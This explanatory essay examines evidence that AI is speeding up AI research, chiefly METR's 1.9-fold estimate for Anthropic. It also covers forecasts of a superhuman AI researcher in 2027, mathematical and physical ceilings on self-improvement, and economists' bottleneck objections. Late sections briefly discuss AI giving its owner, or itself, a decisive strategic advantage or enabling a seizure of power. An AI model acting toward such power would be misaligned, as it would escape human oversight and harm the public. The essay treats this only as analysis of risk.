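The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

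The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would come from an error in the baseline.

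METR guesses, without decisive evidence, that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

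Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figure is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed people who were unsure.

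Anthropic's own private estimate was similar. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

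### A single step or a steeper slope?

Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted reasoning training, which OpenAI already used. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores kept their earlier pace until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, which were too weak at the time. If Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, each company has sped up once and there is no sign of a feedback loop.

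This explanation fits well with the public scores and with METR's remark that other factors were at work in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess about the current acceleration, but METR's reasons for that guess are redacted.

The break may instead have been a single jump caused by Claude Mythos, a more powerful class of model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that an unusually large amount of computing power might explain the jump, in which case progress would later slow again. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models could fit a single jump but argues that scores for Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

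A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would make the lasting acceleration smaller than 1.9-fold. The chart has too few models to choose confidently between the two versions.

Even if the slope is steeper, AI labor may not be the main reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, which is a different quantity. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

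labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 0.55 gives 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The argument shows only what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company may have acted differently. The distinction between labor and compute matters for saturation because a company can copy its AI researchers much more cheaply than it can keep adding chips.

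### Faster tasks and faster progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

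The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks is not the same as making progress faster, and DeepMind's figures illustrate this. Even instant coding would save only limited time, because other parts of a project still depend on people or experiments. If researchers already wrote their code while experiments ran, the project may not get any faster.

The DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The lab's position may have changed since October, or he may have been describing how much AI contributes rather than whether progress has sped up. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contains measurements.

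Figures for individual productivity are usually much higher than those for overall progress. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Staff surveys are not much more reliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some staff put the speed-up as high as twelvefold in October. METR gave these answers limited weight because people had thought about them only briefly.

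### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence, thinks an uplift of roughly that size may be real. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backwards from METR's overall figure in three steps.

1. AI capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total. (If they normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast.) Cotra uses a range of two to three.
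2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, the uplift to labor has to be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed today is higher still, perhaps ten.

An uplift of ten means that every researcher does ten days' work each day, which is worth far more than ten times as many researchers. Cotra warns that the figure is very uncertain. The second step is the most fragile. If computing power for experiments also grew two to three times faster than usual, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it might have, an uplift of two to three would be enough.

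In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt used the same strict definition of uplift and considered even a factor of four very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate is well above that range, so if it is roughly right, cautious observers had underestimated how much AI speeds its own development.

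Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, reached a similar conclusion five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They use this estimate to forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

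| What they extend | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their uplift, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

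All of them expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the methods share inputs. METR's estimate and the staff polls are each used in more than one method, so a mistake in either would shift several dates at once. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish why the model was so far off, and that their quick revision may contain errors. An error that large makes the model a weak guide to next year, though it erred by predicting too little speed-up.

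### How strong the loop has to be

Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) in September, before METR published its assessment. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, but argues that each further advance takes much more effort and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He accepts that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

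A simple feedback formula helps in comparing his figure with METR's. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce f further units. Those produce f² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f).

The loop sustains itself only if f reaches 1. If Naam's result means that f is now between 0.1 and 0.2, AI makes long-run progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would require an f of about 0.41. METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with Naam's unless the speed-up is temporary, but it fits his broader claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

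Naam's calculation also goes out of date if f is rising. A feedback loop that depends on people for most steps may be weak this year but much stronger once AI can do those steps too. Naam doubts that even full automation would set off an explosion, but evidence from a partly automated process can't show whether he is right.

### Telling compounding from a one-off gain

A one-off gain from AI produces its own S-curve. In the table's example, research effort normally doubles every year, progress has settled at a steady rate, and twice the effort brings twice the progress. AI then doubles everyone's output once and never gets any better. The pace of progress doubles immediately, but the easy ideas run out sooner, so the pace drifts back towards normal. The second column shows this slowdown, and the third shows how large the uplift from AI would have to become to keep progress at twice its normal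 pace.

| Time since AI first doubled output | Pace after a one-off uplift (normal = 1) | Uplift needed to keep the pace at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 8 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 16 |

Even holding the pace at 2 therefore requires AI's contribution to double every year. A steady pace would be good evidence that better models keep adding to research speed, but the loop would be running away only if the pace itself kept rising. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing two average rates, so it cannot show whether the pace rose or fell during the past year. Its range of 1.3 to 3 also covers most of the second column, so repeating the assessment once might not reveal the decline.

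Lifland and colleagues also consider a version in which AI's speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026 and reached 1.7-fold in November. That rise could come from compounding or from more employees learning to use the same tools, and gains from wider use must stop once everyone uses them. Comparing how quickly researchers complete the same projects with this year's model and with last year's would distinguish these explanations. If each new model adds a larger gain among people who already use AI heavily, the feedback loop is getting stronger.

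OpenAI's scores are another test. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the company has already had its one acceleration, and the trend in its scores should stay roughly straight. A second acceleration, without faster growth in its computing power for training or experiments, would be hard to explain except through AI's help with research. The time between model generations is also informative, because Ord showed that growth towards infinity requires that interval to shrink rapidly towards zero.

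AECI alone can't provide all of this evidence, because its benchmarks are becoming too easy and its scores could flatten while the models keep improving. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back. Lorica (2026) interprets this finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* as covering the next year as well. By the table's arithmetic, a one-off doubling can lose two-thirds of its extra speed within a year even if no bottleneck appears.

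## How high the ceiling is and what happens below it

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best at AI research. AI software that improves itself on those chips therefore has a ceiling, however strong the feedback is today. The existence of a ceiling doesn't determine how fast software would approach it or what AI could do by the time it got there.

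### Putting a ceiling on the feedback loop

When AI does all the research in the growth model above, software S grows at the rate gS^c, where c stands for u − b. The simplest way to add a ceiling M is to borrow the bracket from the logistic equation:

(dS/dt)/S = g S^c (1 − S/M).

If c is zero, this is the ordinary logistic curve. If c is positive, the percentage growth rate rises at first, because the bracket stays close to 1 until S is a sizable share of M. Setting the derivative of S^c − S^(c+1)/M to zero shows where the rate peaks:

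S/M = c/(1 + c).

If c is 1/3, a little below the 0.39 that Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply, the growth rate peaks when S reaches a quarter of the ceiling. With a ceiling a million times the starting level, S is 250,000 at that point, S^c is 63 and the bracket is 0.75, so the growth rate is 47 times its initial value. With Modis's factor of 14, S is only 3.5 at the peak, and the growth rate is 1.2 times its initial value.

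The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings and for a much weaker feedback, c = 0.05. That value follows from the median estimates of Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | Peak growth rate if c = 1/3 (start = 1) | Peak growth rate if c = 0.05 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.2 | Falls from the start |
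| 1,000 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 47 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion | 4,700 | 3.3 |

If feedback is strong, the amount of acceleration depends almost entirely on the height of the ceiling. Acceleration is at most modest when feedback is weak, even if the ceiling is a trillion times higher than today's level.

Suppose c is 1/3 and the first doubling takes six months. Under the million-fold ceiling, software reaches a quarter of the ceiling after 29 months and 90 percent about 12 days later. Steady growth at the initial rate would take ten years to reach a quarter of the ceiling. Under the 14-fold ceiling, software that starts at the same growth rate reaches 90 percent after 26 months. Both paths are S-curves that reach 90 percent of their ceilings within two and a half years, but at that point software is 13 times better than at the start under the lower ceiling and 900,000 times better under the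 higher one.

The final weeks of the steeper curve aren't realistic, because software would have to double about every four days, far faster than companies can train new models. Training time would stretch out the end of the curve and lower its peak growth rate, without lowering the ceiling.

### What physics allows

Physics sets a ceiling on computing through energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This bound, Landauer's limit, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature.

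Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to derive an energy-efficiency limit for AI chips. An eight-bit arithmetic operation erases roughly ten bits, so a joule can power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. Present chip technology could probably achieve only a 200-fold gain.

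Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which in principle need not release any heat. Nobody has built a useful large computer this way, so reversible computing makes the ceiling uncertain but does not remove it.

Lloyd also derived a much higher limit. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can carry out at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer cannot exceed 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. No design can avoid this limit, because dividing the energy among more components makes each of them slower. The limit is about 500 million times Kurzweil's figure for a computer of similar weight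 that stays cool, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach such limits. It does not help predict when computing will slow down, but it means that a nearby ceiling has to come from something other than basic physics, such as cost or lack of demand.

The human brain is a more practical benchmark. It runs on about 20 watts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 percent. At 10¹⁵, the brain performs about five times as many operations per joule as the chips in Forethought's calculation. Landauer's limit would allow an ideal computer running on the same 20 watts to perform about a million times more operations than the brain.

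*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches a very different result, that the brain already works at 79 percent of its Landauer limit. It counts every new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as erasing the previous one, whether or not the detail matters for thinking. Carlsmith instead asks how much computation would reproduce the brain's performance, which is the relevant question for AI because a machine need not copy the brain's electrical signals.

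The most pessimistic estimate depends on the same issue. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) multiply four numbers: the brain's power use (they take 12 watts), the inefficiency of computers relative to brains (2.7 × 10¹³), the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed (8 billion), and the factor by which it must exceed it (3). They get 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. Even a machine that had to exceed only one person's intelligence would need about 800 times that capacity.

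The inefficiency factor comes from the energy a supercomputer used to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. Stiefel and Coggan accept that AI need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do as much computation. By their formula, an AI equal to one human would use about 270 times American generating capacity. Forethought estimates that all the world's AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of global electricity, and models running on such chips now complete software tasks that take a person a week. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as intelligence, but an intelligence explosion requires AI to succeed only in AI research.

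### How much better AI software could get

Physics gives no direct limit for software, so Davidson and Houlden start from human learning. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a human learner. Allowing for error, they estimate that the gap is between 100-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

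They then list ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
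| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains together gives a factor of between 7,000 and 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 billion because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap to human learning puts the ceiling between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting level. Effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this range with 6 to 16 years of AI progress. At that pace, effective compute would grow by Modis's factor of 14 in about 14 months.

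The part of the estimate about matching human learning is better supported than the part about exceeding it. People learn with about 10²⁴ operations, so learning that efficiently is at least possible, although the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. There is no working example of the gains beyond human learning. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said the method was to ask various people for their guesses and have others review them, and agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold over three years, which is another reason for caution. Forethought's own trillion-fold figure for software draws on the same list, so it isn't independent evidence.

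The bracket (1 − S/M) has almost no effect until software is within about a factor of ten of the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research, r, instead fall by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. At their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 44 doublings away, so r drops below 1 after about eight doublings. Progress then slows down, although software could still improve about 70 billion-fold.

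This is the best form of the saturation objection to an intelligence explosion, because progress can slow even when the ceiling is far away, if returns get steadily worse as software improves. Davidson and Houlden concede that the pattern they chose could be wrong in either direction, since returns might also stay high until software is close to its limit.

Yet their model still predicts very fast progress, because the initial speedup is large. They define the starting point as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median values, the feedback adds only about another sixth to the pace before it fades, but the model still produces three years of AI progress in about ten months. A year of progress here means overall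 progress at recent rates, half of it from software. Across the whole range of values, they find a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

The forecast therefore depends more on the initial jump than on runaway growth. The evidence for the jump includes a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. It also includes simple models of how far extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A tenfold limit would be close to Modis's factor of 14.

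### Further loops after software

Growth could continue after software plateaus. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and then one in which AI and robots build more of them. They estimate the room for growth in each loop by adding up the limits.

| What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates |
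|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | About 50% |
| Software and chip design | 10¹⁸ | About 75% |
| Software, chip design and chip production | 10²³ (10³² with all the Sun's energy) | About 90% |

These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software progress slows after a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops start up later and more slowly. A new chip factory takes years to build, so progress would look like a finished S-curve until the hardware loops took effect.

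The argument resembles Kurzweil's succession of computing paradigms and shares its weakness, since both depend on another growth curve following the current one. This argument is somewhat stronger because the successors already exist as industries. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build, unless raw materials run short.

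### Thresholds below the ceiling

An intelligence explosion that levels off could still transform the world if it levels off high enough. Chalmers defined superintelligence relative to human intelligence, so his argument holds under any ceiling far enough above the human level, and he saw little reason to think that humans are near the top of what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about power in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called a lead large enough to give one group control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a lead depends on how far a group is ahead of its rivals, so a project can gain one even if its growth later flattens.

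Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what might lie below the ceiling. A company might begin with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a million-fold gain in effective compute, it would have 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also be better than a top human expert, by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. The estimate is only a guess, but a million-fold gain is the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling. If software permanently stopped improving at that point, the company would still have far more research capacity than any human institution.

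Davidson and colleagues add that an explosion driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, because it would need no new chips or factories. The height of the ceiling matters here because rivals can catch up if the leader soon reaches a low ceiling and stops improving, whereas a high ceiling may let the leader make years' worth of progress before anyone else gets started.

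The economist Noah Smith took the threshold argument furthest when he introduced Naam's sceptical essay on his blog in September 2026. He called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion but wasn't sure the debate matters much in practice. He wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 is "going to look godlike" with or without an explosion in 2027.

Smith's remark is a good answer to people who think that refuting the explosion makes AI unimportant. It is a weaker answer to Modis, because it depends on ordinary progress continuing for another fourteen years, which Modis disputes on saturation grounds. It also leaves out the importance of timing. A government that has until 2040 to prepare can pass laws, observe their effects and correct them, but it could do little of that before 2027.

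The threshold argument is also incomplete, because nobody knows how capable AI must be to give its owner, or the AI itself, decisive power. Without knowing that level, a forecaster can't say whether a given ceiling is low enough to be safe. A factor of 14 sounds much less reassuring if AI starts level with the best human researchers than if it starts far below human ability.

### Is more intelligence enough?

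Modis argues that the world would change little even if computing power kept growing. He expects demand for it to run out at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10⁵⁰ operations per second that he attributes to Kurzweil, which puts his ceiling at 10²⁵ or lower. On Carlsmith's central estimate, 10²⁵ operations per second equals the computing power of ten billion human brains, so a ceiling at that level would not rule out a machine with more raw computing power than the whole human race.

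His second argument is that intellectual power alone achieves little. The most intelligent people, he notes, are generally not the richest, most powerful or most creative. This is a fair warning against equating intelligence with success, but differences among people are small compared with the predicted gap between people and machines, and a clever person can't make a million copies of himself to work on the same project. Humans dominate other animals largely because they can learn and plan together, even though most individuals have little power.

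Modis also argues that machines are stuck in a circle, because they would need bodies to learn about the physical world but would need that knowledge to build the bodies. *The industrial explosion* suggests a way out, in which AI first directs human workers. Better planning and instruction could bring the average manual worker close to the productivity of the best, without any robots. Human physical limits would keep this gain moderate, and demand for more physical labor could then drive the development of robots. How fast people would adapt, and whether regulators would let them, is uncertain.

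Modis's last reason for calm is that societies control runaway trends without planning to. American road deaths rose exponentially until the mid-1920s, then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades, although the number of cars kept growing. He sees this as a natural balance. The rate has since fallen by about half, so the balance was not fixed, but he is right that public alarm and new rules can limit a danger. They did so over decades, though, and after hundreds of thousands of visible deaths. A society has fewer chances to learn this way if most of the change comes within a year or two.

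### The tasks that hold up the rest

Economists have a stronger argument for limited effects, that slow but essential tasks hold back the whole economy as well as AI research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a growth model in 2019. History is consistent with the argument, since trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded about 3 percent a year, even as steam power, electricity and computers spread.

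A simple version shows what the argument implies for the ceiling. Suppose that AI can do a share s of all work and does it A times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. If every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/A).

| Share of work AI can do | Output if AI is 14 times as fast | Output if AI is a million times as fast |
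|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 12 | 100 |
| 100% | 14 | 1,000,000 |

If people still do a tenth of the work, Modis's factor of 14 delivers more than half of the maximum possible gain from AI, so the height of the software ceiling hardly matters. The two ceilings lead to very different economies only when people have almost nothing left to do.

The human share may shrink as AI takes over the remaining tasks. This is plausible for tasks that need skill, but less so for tasks that need time, such as running clinical trials and building large plants, or tasks that the law reserves for people.

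Physical production may be able to grow faster than this suggests. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites a design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labor could build. He finds that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. But the article argues that such studies are far too rare, and that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. A claim that superhuman AI would deliver near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two has to address both questions.

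Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. Similar work has sometimes succeeded without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take rockets to the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples because they were successful.

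The article also explains why economic output is a poor guide to danger. An economy a hundred times larger might or might not include AI that can build biological weapons, and some economists point out that measured growth could fall under full automation. The slowest tasks limit total output because all production depends on them, but they limit a weapon, a cyberattack or a seizure of power only if that project needs them.
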